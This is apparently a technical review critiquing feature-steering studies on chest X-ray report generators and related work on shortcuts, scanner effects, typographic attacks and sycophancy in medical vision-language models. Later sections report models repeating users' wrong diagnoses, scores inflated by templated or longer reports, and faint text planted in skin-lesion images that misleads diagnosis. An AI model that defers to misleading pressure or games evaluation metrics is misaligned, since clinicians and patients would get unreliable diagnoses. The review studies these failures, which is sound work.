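Feature 5872 is active in every study, and on about 50 times as many tokens as either of the others, yet all three have nearly the same effect. In a typical set of 100 studies, feature 16965 would be active in about three, and those three reports would have to gain nine false findings each to account for its effect. Feature 15810 would be active in fewer than one. It tends to be active when RadVLM gets stuck repeating a phrase, so one such report might conceivably supply all 30 extra errors, but the result would then depend on a single report and would not show an average effect. Activations below 2 could also contribute. Still, the similarity is easier to explain if much of the effect comes from something other than the feature.

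Noël (2026) warns about samples of this size in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*. In experiments on removing features from small text-only Gemma models, every mechanism that seemed to hold on 96 text sequences but hadn't yet been tested on a larger sample failed when tested on 384. The original effects had been statistically significant and had plausible explanations. Noël withdrew five claims as a result.

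The number of comparisons makes matters worse. Four layers, 500 features and four error types give 8,000 estimates, and testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 400 false positives if there were no real effects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known demonstration of this problem. Neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain and found regions that appeared to respond to human emotions, because they had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did correct for the number of tests when they removed features tied to single words from text-only models. The expected drop in the word's score remained significant in 178 of 208 layers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues rank their features without testing whether any effect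 differs from zero.

The screen can also miss important features, because other parts of a model may compensate for a removed one. Cho and colleagues found that the degree of compensation depends on the dictionary. When they removed a word's feature using dictionaries from the LlamaScope family, the word returned to near its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, while features from two other families were harder to replace. RadVLM may therefore still use a concept even when Δ is small.

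None of this biases the test scores, since the researchers measured those on separate studies. But the noise weakens claims about what particular features do, and the strongest features on each list will probably have smaller effects on new reports. Retesting the top 50 features at each layer on 1,000 new studies would cut the random error by a factor of three. This would take another 200,000 reports, about as many as the original screen.

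### When almost every feature has the same effect

At layer 16, removing any one of 450 features lowered the number of severity errors, and only 14 features had the opposite effect. At layer 24, removing any one of 494 features raised the number of false findings. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the layers specialise and cite it as a reason to steer all four layers.

The 494 features probably don't all help to prevent false findings. The shortlist includes features that are more active in bad reports as well as those more active in good ones, and at least some of the former probably cause errors. A simpler explanation is that disturbing layer 24 by removing any feature makes RadVLM's reports slightly worse. If so, we can learn little about a feature from a positive Δ at this layer.

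The severity result might have a similar cause. For most features at layer 16, removing the feature led to more missing findings, which left fewer findings whose severity the model could get wrong. The number of wrong locations should then have fallen too, but it rose for 273 features and fell for 155, so this can be only part of the explanation.

An unusual baseline can't explain the pattern by itself, unless the researchers generated a separate one for each layer. The screen compares all 500 features with the same unedited reports, so if those reports happened to contain four more severity errors than usual, every Δ would shift by −0.04 and most would come out negative. But that shift should affect every layer alike, and at layer 8 the split for severity was fairly even, with 234 features lowering the errors and 184 raising them.

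The cause could also lie in the code. The paper recommends the residual update for steering but doesn't specify which form of edit the screen used. If the screen used full replacement, each run also removed the reconstruction error, which would cause the same damage for all 500 features at a layer. This would explain why the shift differs between layers and how removing a feature that is almost never active could change so many reports.

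### Controls that would decide

The quickest check is to run the screen without removing any feature, while still passing the activations through the same code. If the number of errors changes, the procedure itself caused the change. The second check is to remove features from outside the shortlist. If nearly all of those also raise false findings at layer 24, the 494 have no special role, and it is more useful to measure how far a feature's Δ exceeds the average for random features. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report neither check.

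The random features need to match the chosen ones in the size of the edit, because removing a strongly active feature disturbs the model more. Noël found that the typical edit was four times as large for the most frequently active features as for the rarest. In one comparison, rare features had less effect than a control group, but more effect after dividing by the size of the edit. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches whole lists of features by adding random ones from the same pool, one at a time, until the vector they would remove is about as long as the one removed by the chosen features.

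Random directions would be a weaker control than real features. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a steering vector for one task had a normalised effect of 0.544 in a Qwen model, compared with 0.175 for a random direction of the same length. Three meaningful vectors of the same length that were not meant for the task scored even higher, between 0.612 and 0.665, so beating the random direction did not show that the vector was specific to its task. In a Llama model, the target vector scored 0.824 and none of the alternatives exceeded 0.085. Because RadVLM's decoder comes from the Qwen family, it would be risky to assume that RadVLM's features are specific.

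Some steering effects pass strict controls. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), mean-difference vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average. Control vectors had effects close to zero, whether they matched the mean-difference vectors in length, were built from shuffled labels, or disturbed unrelated outputs just as much.

An equivalent test for RadVLM would steer with random suppress and boost lists of the same size as the chosen lists, then compare the resulting reports. At the speed of the original screen, one random list would take about 20 minutes on the 3,314 test studies, and 20 lists would take less than seven hours. If the random lists improved the reports as much as the chosen ones, the edit might still be useful, but the screen's selection of features would not explain the improvement.

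## What steering changed in chest X-ray reports

Steering raised the average GREEN score of all three models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. The gains were small but statistically significant. However, RadVLM's steered reports contained more clinically significant errors than its unsteered ones, because false findings increased by more than missed findings decreased.

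### Scores on the MIMIC-CXR test set

The researchers trained separate dictionaries and feature lists for each model. They chose the steering strength and the number of features using 200 validation studies, then scored each model on 3,314 test images with and without steering. In the table, K is the number of features they took from the top of each ranking. BERTScore is a general measure of text similarity, with no medical knowledge built in. Higher is better for every score, and 100 is perfect.

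| Model | Strength | K | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 0.2 | 20 | 27.7 → 28.8 | 18.6 → 21.0 | 47.7 → 50.3 | 52.9 → 53.0 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 0.5 | 10 | 28.5 → 31.4 | 16.8 → 19.4 | 53.3 → 52.6 | 48.9 → 54.0 |
| CheXOne | 0.5 | 100 | 22.3 → 24.9 | 18.9 → 20.2 | 35.5 → 38.7 | 49.5 → 54.6 |

RadCliQ also improved on all three models. The researchers tested the significance of the GREEN gain by recalculating it on 10,000 random resamples of the test reports, and found p < 0.001 for every model. They report no such test for the other scores.

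Resampling accounts for luck in which patients are in the test set, but not for differences between runs. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, scored what appears to be the same unsteered RadVLM on the same test set and got a GREEN of 29.1, which is higher than the steered score of 28.8. The two teams' GREEN scores for unsteered LLaVA-Rad are almost identical (28.6 and 28.5), so the scoring software probably isn't the reason. A different prompt or a different way of picking tokens could explain the gap. Steered RadVLM still scores higher on RadGraph F1 (21.0 against 19.0) and CheXbert F1 (50.3 against 49.0), but such details can change GREEN by at least as much as the one-point gain from steering.

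On the other two models, some of the gain may come from wording. BERTScore rose by five points on both, while LLaVA-Rad's CheXbert F1, which covers only the 14 observations, fell slightly. *ReEvalMed* (2025) found that rephrasing or reordering a report can lower its RadGraph F1 even when the meaning stays the same. A steered report with more typical phrasing could therefore score higher without being more accurate.

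### Recalculating the composite score

The abstract gives relative gains of 5.4% for RadVLM, 7.2% for LLaVA-Rad and 17.0% for CheXOne. These refer to a composite that the researchers define as

Composite = 0.4 × GREEN + 0.3 × RadGraph F1 + 0.2 × CheXbert F1 + 0.1 × BERTScore

The printed composites don't all match this formula:

| Model | Composite as printed | Composite from the formula | Printed gain | Recalculated gain |
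|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 31.5 → 33.2 | 31.5 → 33.2 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 33.3 → 35.7 | 32.0 → 34.3 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| CheXOne | 25.0 → 29.2 | 26.6 → 29.2 | 17.0% | 9.7% |

For CheXOne, the baseline is too low, which inflates the gain. Its four components rose by 11.7%, 6.8%, 9.1% and 10.3%, and a weighted average can't rise by a larger percentage than its fastest-rising component, so no set of weights could produce a gain of 17%.

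The error matters because Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use this figure to argue that steering complements reinforcement learning, which CheXOne's developers had already applied. CheXOne's 9.7% gain is still the largest in relative terms, but only slightly, and LLaVA-Rad gained more GREEN points. CheXOne's baseline may also understate its ability, since the researchers ran it without the written reasoning it can produce before a report. The result does show that a model trained with reinforcement learning can still respond to steering.

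### How GREEN can rise when errors increase

The table gives the number of significant errors in RadVLM's reports on MIMIC-CXR and IU-Xray before and after steering.

| Error | MIMIC-CXR | Change | IU-Xray | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 → 6,417 | +1,112 | 2,140 → 2,363 | +223 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 → 7,234 | −654 | 6,498 → 5,648 | −850 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 → 1,208 | +168 | 203 → 279 | +76 |
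| Wrong severity | 881 → 953 | +72 | 310 → 245 | −65 |
| False comparison | 194 → 136 | −58 | 299 → 221 | −78 |
| Missing comparison | 71 → 66 | −5 | 115 → 96 | −19 |
| Total | 15,379 → 16,014 | +635 | 9,565 → 8,852 | −713 |

On MIMIC-CXR, steering reduced missing findings by about one for every five reports but added about one false finding for every three reports. False findings rose by 21%, even though the edit gives suppression priority over boosting. The paper gives no such counts for LLaVA-Rad or CheXOne, so we can't tell whether steering also led to fewer missing findings and more false ones in those models' reports.

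GREEN could still rise because of how *GREEN* defines the score:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

A report with no matched findings scores zero. A report with three matches and three errors scores 3/6 = 0.50. If steering recovers one missing finding and adds one false finding, the report has four matches and still three errors, so it scores 4/7 = 0.57. If steering adds two false findings instead of one, the score stays at 4/8 = 0.50.

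Recovering a missing finding turns an error into a match, so GREEN's numerator grows by one and its denominator stays the same. A false finding only adds one to the denominator. The score therefore stays level when the number of new false findings per recovered finding equals 1/GREEN. That is 2 for a report that scores 0.50, but 3.6 for one that scores 0.277, RadVLM's average. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry but say that a recovery moves the score about twice as much as a false finding, which is true only for scores near 0.5. The lower a report's score, the more false findings it can gain per recovery before the score falls. RadVLM gained about two errors of false finding, location or severity for each missing finding it recovered, well below 3.6.

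The number of matches isn't published, but we can estimate it by treating all 3,314 reports as one long report. A GREEN of 0.277 and 15,379 errors imply about 5,900 matches. Adding the 654 recovered findings gives a steered GREEN of 0.290, close to the actual 0.288, so the estimate is reasonable. By this estimate, steering raised the share of the radiologists' findings that RadVLM mentioned by about five points, to just under 48%, and lowered the share of RadVLM's findings that were in the reference by about two points, to just over 50%. Only about 37% of the findings that steering added were right.

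### Fuller reports or more false alarms

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and defend it. They argue that the steered model writes more complete reports, with some repeated stock phrases, and doesn't fabricate at random. Part of their evidence is the text that activates the features. One boosted feature responds to "There is no evidence of pneumothorax", which they describe as a habit of careful reporting. One suppressed feature responds to "No pleural effusions. No pulmonary edema. No pneumonia.", which they describe as a template trap. These phrases are very similar, and the labels seem to depend more on whether each feature was boosted or suppressed than on the content of the text.

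Their examples of failures also look more serious than harmless repetition. In one IU-Xray case, steering added a compressed vertebra that the radiologist hadn't reported, and GREEN fell from 1.00 to 0.50. In another, the unsteered report correctly described a catheter and an otherwise normal chest, but the steered report added a pleural effusion and atelectasis, and GREEN fell to 0.20.

The researchers rightly point out that missing a pneumothorax is worse than mentioning a harmless variation in the outline of the heart, but the counts don't show which findings steering recovered or invented. *CRIMSON* would help because it weights errors by urgency: 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for a non-urgent finding that changes treatment, 0.25 for a minor one and 0 for a benign one. Going by the counts alone, the edit does more good than harm on MIMIC-CXR only if a missing finding is at least twice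 as harmful as one of the new errors.

Some of the recovered findings may also be normal findings. *RadAgent* (2026) points out that GREEN gives normal and abnormal findings equal weight, so a template full of normal findings can score well even if it misses the main abnormality. In one of the successful examples printed, GREEN rose from 0 to 0.75 although both reports missed a nodule in the right lower lung, probably a remnant of old inflammation. The steered report's matches appear to be normal findings, such as the absence of pleural effusion.

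The researchers also point out that RadGraph F1, CheXbert F1, BERTScore and RadCliQ improved as well, which they say confirms that the gain isn't metric gaming. Agreement between scores does rule out crude gaming, such as what happened when Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM to maximise RadGraph F1 alone. That score rose from 19.0 to 20.1, but CheXbert F1 fell from 49.0 to 34.1 and the reports shrank to less than half their length.

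However, all these scores can rise while a model makes more false statements. Adding findings raises an F1 score if the fraction of them that are correct is more than half the current F1. For RadVLM, that threshold was about 24% for CheXbert F1 and 9% for RadGraph F1, and the equivalent threshold for GREEN was about 22%. Each score counts slightly different items, but if about 37% of the added findings were correct, we would expect all three scores to rise.

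Some of the scores are also poor at detecting false findings. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, compared pairs of candidate reports for the same X-ray and checked whether each score was higher for the report in which radiologists had found fewer false findings. This was true of GREEN 71.4% of the time and of RadGraph F1 67.2% of the time. For CheXbert F1 and BERTScore it was about 56%, which wasn't significantly better than chance. The test covered only 50 X-rays, and it used real reports written for other patients, not reports generated by a model.

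RadCliQ's improvement may be better evidence. *CRIMSON* includes three cases that test whether a metric penalises false findings, and three radiologists agreed on the correct rankings. RadCliQ passed all three cases, RadGraph passed one, and GREEN, CheXbert and BERTScore passed none. But three cases are very few, and RadVLM's RadCliQ score improved only slightly, from −1.193 to −1.159.

Longer reports could explain part of the GREEN gain. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used GREEN to guide the training of CheXagent, another chest X-ray model. In one version, the average report grew from 56 to 140 words, mostly through repetition. The team then introduced a length-controlled GREEN. When a report is longer than its reference, this version divides the score by the ratio of the report's length to the reference's. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues give neither this score nor the length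 of the steered reports, but they do say steering causes some repetition.

GREEN and the total number of errors disagree about RadVLM, so it matters which better reflects a radiologist's judgement. In the original validation of *GREEN*, the GREEN model's total error count had a rank correlation of 0.79 with radiologists' counts, compared with 0.63 for the score. The score was slightly better at predicting which of two reports radiologists preferred (62% against 57%), but that difference could easily be chance. A hospital that worries about false alarms should therefore go by the error counts, which got worse on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers suggest that such a hospital could use its own validation cases to choose a lower steering strength. This is reasonable, but they don't show how false findings change with strength, so it isn't clear that a weaker edit would keep the recovered findings.

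### Results on IU-Xray

The results on IU-Xray are more favourable. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues applied the dictionaries, feature lists and settings from MIMIC-CXR to 3,307 IU-Xray studies without adjustment. This is a stricter test of transfer than that of Li and colleagues, who report a different best strength for each dataset. GREEN rose from 49.7 to 53.6 and RadGraph F1 from 24.7 to 28.9. The printed composite scores are again slightly inaccurate, but the gain is about 5% whether printed or corrected scores are used.

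Steering reduced missing findings by 850 and increased false findings by 223, so about four in five of the added findings were right. Total errors fell by 7.5%. Even if a false finding is considered twice as harmful as a missing one, the steered reports are preferable here.

It isn't clear why the trade-off was so much better than on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers attribute the drop in total errors to steering, which recovered more missing findings on shorter reports. Another possibility is that many of the recovered findings were normal ones, which are easy to get right if most patients don't have the condition. CheXbert F1, which mainly measures accuracy on abnormalities, fell from 49.2 to 47.0, as one would expect if steering improved the normal statements more than the diagnoses.

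The edit had an effect on data from more than one hospital. The researchers conclude from this that the features belong to the model and aren't artefacts of MIMIC-CXR. But they didn't try random features on either dataset, so the results can't show that these particular features are responsible for the effect.

### Whether different models share the same features

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also claim that boost features are similar across the three models, while suppress features are specific to each model. If so, developers could reuse some of what they learn about boosting in one model when they steer another, but would have to search for suppress features in each model.

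Features from separate dictionaries can't be matched directly, so the researchers compared their effects:

1. For each model and layer, take up to 100 of the strongest boost features and up to 100 of the strongest suppress features.
2. Average each group's effects on false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severities when the features are removed one at a time. This gives a profile of four numbers.
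3. Calculate the cosine similarity between two models' profiles and average it over the four steered layers.

The boost profiles had cosines of 0.91 to 0.95. The suppress profiles were less alike, with a cosine of 0.25 for LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. A related measure compares the share of features that mainly affect each type of error, where 1 means identical shares. It ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 for boost features and from 0.41 to 0.58 for suppress features.

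A profile describes what happens to the errors, not what the features represent, so a feature for rib fractures in one model and a feature for normal lungs in another could have the same profile.

The method could also produce this contrast even if boost features were no more universal than suppress features. Choosing features for their most positive or most negative effects pushes their profiles up or down, respectively. Suppose that this selection adds (0.03, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01) to the boost profiles of two models and the negatives of these numbers to their suppress profiles. Suppose also that removing any feature does some general damage, as the screen on RadVLM suggests, and that this damage adds (0.03, 0.03, 0, 0) in one model and (0.01, 0.05, 0, 0) in the other.

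- The boost profiles are (0.06, 0.07, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.04, 0.09, 0.01, 0.01), with a cosine of 0.96.
- The suppress profiles are (0, −0.01, −0.01, −0.01) and (−0.02, 0.01, −0.01, −0.01), with a cosine of 0.22.

These invented numbers come close to the published cosines. In the boost profiles, the general damage adds to the effect of selection. In the suppress profiles, it cancels most of that effect, and the small remainder can have almost any direction. Comparing the profiles of randomly chosen features would be a useful check. If those also had cosines above 0.9, the similarity would be weak evidence about boosting.

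The confidence intervals are also inconclusive. The researchers calculated them by resampling the values for the four layers 10,000 times, but four values allow only 35 different resamples. The intervals measure how consistent the layers are and leave out the noise from estimating each feature's effect on only 100 reports. The researchers say that the intervals for boost and suppress features never overlap, but in their table the intervals for the second measure do overlap for RadVLM and CheXOne, running from 0.56 to 0.94 for boost features and from 0.45 to 0.71 for suppress features.

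A direct test would be to use what two models' boost features have in common to improve the reports of one of them. The researchers leave this to future work.

### Cost and gains compared with reinforcement learning

The table compares steering with the reinforcement learning run on RadVLM, which Gundersen and colleagues carried out and scored on the same test set.

| | Steering | Reinforcement learning |
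|---|---|---|
| Processor hours | About 27 | About 350 |
| GREEN | 27.7 → 28.8 | 29.1 → 32.7 |
| RadGraph F1 | 18.6 → 21.0 | 19.0 → 25.8 |
| CheXbert F1 | 47.7 → 50.3 | 49.0 → 57.0 |
| BERTScore | 52.9 → 53.0 | 53.3 → 59.2 |
| Composite gain, recalculated | 5.4% | 17.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced about three times the gain of steering but used 13 times the computing. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the reward was RadCliQ, which draws on RadGraph, CheXbert and BERTScore. However, GREEN wasn't part of the reward, and it also rose more than three times as much with reinforcement learning as with steering.

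The compute figures are approximate. The 350 hours come from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, while Gundersen and colleagues list 32 processors without giving a total. The 27 hours for steering seem to leave out the search for the best settings, but trying all 24 combinations of strength and K on 200 studies should add only about half an hour at the speed of the feature screen. Steering also makes each report take up to 5% longer to generate, which a retrained model avoids.

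Reinforcement learning may also better suit a reader who worries about false alarms. The average report length fell from 207 to 171 characters, so the higher GREEN score probably didn't come from adding text. But Gundersen and colleagues don't count errors by type, so it isn't certain that false findings fell.

Preference training can also bring large gains. Hein and colleagues raised GREEN by 31.9% on CheXagent and by 18.9% on its stronger successor, CheXagent-2. Steering raised it by 3.9% to 11.7% on the three models where it was tested. But Hein and colleagues also used GREEN to choose their training pairs, so some of their gain may come from optimizing for the metric itself. With length control, the gain on CheXagent-2 was 14.1%, and its average CheXbert score rose by only 2.4%.

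Nobody has yet steered the version of RadVLM that Gundersen and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. Doing so would show whether the gains from steering and reinforcement learning combine, and whether steering still adds false findings after training has made the model's reports shorter. The experiment would be easy to run because the two teams share several members and already have both the model and the steering code.

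## Suppressing shortcuts, scanner effects and deference to misleading prompts

Medical models sometimes rely on the wrong evidence. A model might report a pneumothorax because it detects the drain that treats one, assess a tissue sample differently because a different scanner produced the image, or repeat a diagnosis because the user suggested it. Researchers have used internal features to reduce the first two problems, but mainly in models that handle only images. They seem to have tried only prompting to reduce deference in medical image-text models.

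### A chest drain as a shortcut for pneumothorax

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A model that has learned to detect drains can score well on a typical dataset and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built an extreme version of this problem from CheXpert. Their 1,152 training X-rays came from 576 patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither, so a model could fit the labels equally well by detecting the disease or the drain. The test set had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination where the model is least accurate.

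They kept the weights of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray image encoder, fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output of 768 numbers. To find the shortcut automatically, they did the following:

1. Train a Top-K dictionary on RAD-DINO's output and keep the 120 features that best separate X-rays with and without a pneumothorax.
2. Ask a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to score each feature from 0 to 10. One prompt asked whether the feature marks a tube, drain, catheter or line. Another asked whether it marks any cue that isn't evidence of pneumothorax.
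3. Rank a separate pool of 600 X-rays by how strongly they activate the features that scored at least 8. Within each diagnosis, pair the top 40% with the bottom 40%.
4. Compute the mean difference between the two sides, and add further directions along which the paired differences vary most. Eight directions worked better than one.
5. Train the classifier with a penalty for relying on these directions.

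The tube prompt selected 24 features. The broader prompt selected 38, including features for ECG leads, black image borders and printed text such as "portable".

In its simplest form, with one direction v and classifier weights w, training minimises

loss = classification error + λ(w · v)²

The penalty is zero when the classifier gives no weight to the drain direction. The penalty changes how the classifier learns instead of editing a finished model, so it isn't steering.

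Deleting a shortcut feature removes the wrong evidence, but unlike the penalty, it can't make the classifier give more weight to the right evidence. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, one for a drain and one for a collapsed lung, and the classifier reports a collapsed lung when its score exceeds 0.5. Every training X-ray is either (1, 1) or (0, 0), so the weights (0.9, 0.1) classify them all correctly. An untreated patient with a collapsed lung has no drain, so their X-ray is (0, 1). It scores only 0.1, and the classifier misses it. The penalty pushes the weights towards (0, 1), which would give this patient a score of 1. Deleting the drain number from the original classifier would leave the untreated patient at 0.1 and lower the treated patient's score from 1 to 0.1, so the classifier would miss both.

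### How much the penalty achieved

With ordinary training, the classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. It reached 56.0% when trained on data with all four combinations in equal numbers, and several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded that.

The 56% that Fel and colleagues treat as the ceiling is low. Random guessing would average 50% in each group and about 40% in the worst of four groups this size. One patient can change a group's score by four percentage points, so the claim that some versions beat balanced training is weak. The improvement over ordinary training is more convincing.

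The language model seems to have found the right features. The eight directions captured 98% of the length of a drain direction that the researchers computed from drain labels, whereas eight random directions would capture about 10%. But the method still depended on labels. The pool of 600 X-rays contained 150 of each combination, which requires drain labels to assemble, and the researchers also used labelled validation cases to choose their settings. A hospital that had these images could train on them instead.

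Simpler methods that delete the drain direction from the activations also closed most of the gap. This is expected with a linear classifier, because deleting a direction from its input has the same effect as giving that direction zero weight. Either way, the classifier has to learn from the rest of the activations.

Deleting a direction is less reliable inside a deeper network. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2, a general image model, to classify birds while deleting the direction for the photo's background at one layer. A linear detector at that layer could then barely detect the background (area under the ROC curve 0.59), but a nonlinear detector still scored above 0.98, and linear detectors worked again two layers later. A steering edit that removes a drain direction at one layer could fail in the same way.

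*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes the closest equivalent for image-text models, using the general model CLIP. The method compares images with and without a misleading cue, selects the dictionary features that are more active when the cue is present, and sets them to zero without retraining. If the cue were a drain on a chest X-ray, the method could easily select features of the disease as well, because patients with drains usually have a pneumothorax. Fel and colleagues avoided this by comparing images within each diagnosis.

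Even a careful comparison won't help if one feature represents both the disease and the shortcut, as with the feature for pneumothorax and tubes that Renzulli and colleagues found in MedCLIP. Research on the internal causes of shortcuts in medical models is also very new. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the parts of a chest X-ray model responsible for a bias from annotations on the images, and reports no known earlier work that had located such a mechanism in a medical vision transformer.

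### Scanner and staining effects

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in different ways, and image models pick up these differences along with the biology. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these differences from H0-mini, a pathology image model.

The researchers had 8,141 prostate tissue samples, each imaged by two scanners. They trained a dictionary of 3,840 features on both sets of images, then a linear classifier to predict the scanner from the features. They set the features most typical of the second scanner to zero, which they call masking. Finally, they trained another linear classifier, using only images from the first scanner, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

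The table gives the area under the ROC curve, multiplied by 100, so random guessing scores 50. The first row averages the two familiar scanners, and the second averages the four kinds of image left out of training.

| Test images | Original vectors | Dictionary, no masking | 256 features masked | 3,500 features masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, average | 68.39 | 69.32 | 69.57 | 69.18 |
| Unseen, average | 61.42 | 60.87 | 61.03 | 62.16 |
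| Another part of the prostate | 65.38 | 65.53 | 65.83 | 67.74 |
| Thin slices | 60.48 | 57.78 | 57.80 | 58.63 |
| Thick slices | 58.17 | 58.40 | 58.44 | 59.62 |
| Longer staining | 61.67 | 61.79 | 62.04 | 62.67 |

On familiar images, the best result was 1.18 points above that of the original vectors. Most of that gain came from switching to the dictionary, and masking added only 0.25 points. On unseen images, masking 256 features gave a lower score than the original vectors, and masking 1,024 lowered it further, to 60.20. The average rose above the original only when the researchers masked at least 3,000 of the 3,840 features. Scores on thin slices did not recover at any level of masking.

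The gain on unseen images is hard to attribute to the removal of scanner information. Witte and colleagues masked features starting with those most typical of the second scanner, so the 340 that remained were most typical of the first. All four unseen sets also came from the first scanner. A simpler explanation is that a classifier with only 340 inputs overfits less. Masking 3,500 random features would test this, but the researchers report random masking only for a separate measure of how the vectors cluster, not for predicting relapse.

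Masking too many features can also remove useful biological information. When the researchers instead masked the 3,500 features most typical of either scanner, the validation score fell from 71.45 to 68.81 on the first scanner and from 70.97 to 68.73 on the second.

The drain experiment and EXPOSE both use image-only models and train a new classifier after the edit. No one seems to have tried the same on scanner effects in BiomedCLIP or MedCLIP. Editing a report generator would be harder, because its decoder has already learned to use the features that the edit removes.

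### Misleading text in images

Another weakness of image-text models is that they can read words in the image. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) wrote faint phrases such as "biopsy negative for carcinoma" on photographs of skin lesions. They measured how far each phrase pulled the image's vector towards the vector for the same words, compared with unrelated phrases. The pull was 0.37 for BiomedCLIP, 0.33 for PubMedCLIP (another medical model) and 0.27 for the general CLIP, where zero means no effect. Neutral text of the same size had a pull of 0.04, so the meaning of the words mattered.

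The effect depends on the size of the letters when they reach the encoder, and text less than 6 pixels high had little effect. Cropping to the lesion before resizing is a sensible preprocessing step, but it can make an attack work by keeping the letters larger. In one example, the letters were 9.1 pixels high after cropping and resizing, compared with 2.6 pixels when the whole photograph was shrunk.

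Paul and colleagues tested a system in which BiomedCLIP retrieves similar past cases and a second model, LLaVA-Med or Qwen2.5-VL, gives the diagnosis. The retrieved cases and the diagnosis were both wrong 55% of the time with cropping, compared with 35% without it. Since the only options were cancer and no cancer, two wrong answers always agreed, so comparing them couldn't reveal the error. They also cite Clusmann and colleagues, who misled image-text models with text in six types of medical image. Having a second copy of the model check the answer didn't solve the problem for three of the four models.

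An internal edit can reduce this weakness without retraining. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that process text in CLIP's image encoder. An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer that move information between positions. The team ranked the heads by how much attention they put on patches containing text, then switched them off one at a time. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on images with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point.

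The final selection never exceeded about 10% of the heads. On everyday photographs with misleading labels, accuracy rose by up to 22 points. Hufe and colleagues showed that the heads cause the problem, since the attack grew stronger when the heads were made to attend more to the text and weaker when they were made to attend less. They report that the method also substantially protects a medical model for skin lesions.

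This is the clearest example of an internal edit successfully countering misleading evidence in an image-text model, and BiomedCLIP would be an obvious model to try next. Chest X-rays may be harder than skin photographs because they often contain useful text, such as the marker that distinguishes left from right, and a model that can't read might mislocate findings more often.

### How often models give in to the user

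Misleading text in the prompt is a more common problem, since any user can supply it by accident. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 2,122 medical images and added a wrong suggestion to each question, for example from a patient who had searched online or a student who quoted a professor. The models repeated the wrong suggestion in 38.5% to 98.8% of cases. GPT-4.1 did so in 59.2% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 46.0%. LLaVA-Med had the highest rate, at 98.8%, compared with 55.4% for LLaVA-1.5, a general model from the same series.

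*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* gives similar figures for 16 models and seven kinds of pressure. On average, pressure changed 43.6% of the answers that commercial models got right without it, compared with 53.3% for general open models and 70.5% for medical ones.

These rates don't show how often models would defer to misleading prompts in ordinary use. Yuan and colleagues kept only prompts that had worked in early trials, and the seven-pressure benchmark includes only questions on which pressure had already changed at least one model's answer. *EchoBench* also counts cases where the model would have chosen the suggested wrong answer anyway. The commercial models in both tests are now several generations old, but steering researchers still often study LLaVA-Med.

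Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, argue that models trade off avoiding hallucinations against resisting pressure. They tested six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,151 cases. Qwen3-VL had the lowest hallucination score but never kept its answer through all three challenges, one of which was a claim that a senior radiologist disagreed. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, IDEFICS2 was the most resistant, but it kept its answer in only 30% of the cases it had answered correctly, and its hallucination score was more than twice Qwen3-VL's.

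Part of this trade-off may come from how the scores are calculated. The hallucination score falls when a model is more confident in its words, while the sycophancy score rises when a model is more confident in the answer it gives up. Two models that always give in will therefore seem to show a trade-off if one is more confident than the other. Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5 come close to this case. Both gave in almost every time on VQA-RAD, but Qwen3-VL had the higher sycophancy score (0.92 against 0.75) and the lower hallucination score (0.31 against 0.94). Aranya and Desai suggest that training models to follow instructions causes the trade-off, but they didn't test this.

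### What happens inside the model

The seven-pressure study attributes deference to a shift in attention. In the open models tested, social pressure raised average attention to the words expressing that pressure from 0.045 to 0.076, with the largest change in layers 10 to 25. The 0.045 baseline is hard to interpret because a prompt without pressure contains no such words.

The researchers designed a prompt, VIPER, to reverse the shift. It has the model first summarise the objective findings, leaving out any social pressure, and then answer from the summary. The table compares VIPER with three simpler prompts. Resistance is the share of previously lost correct answers that the model now kept, averaged over models.

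| Prompt | Attention to pressure | Resistance, all 16 models | Resistance, four medical models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as a confident expert | 0.057 | 35.8% | 39.7% |
| Reason step by step | 0.054 | 24.5% | 34.9% |
| Focus on the image | 0.053 | 24.9% | 36.5% |
| VIPER | 0.052 | 40.6% | 36.9% |

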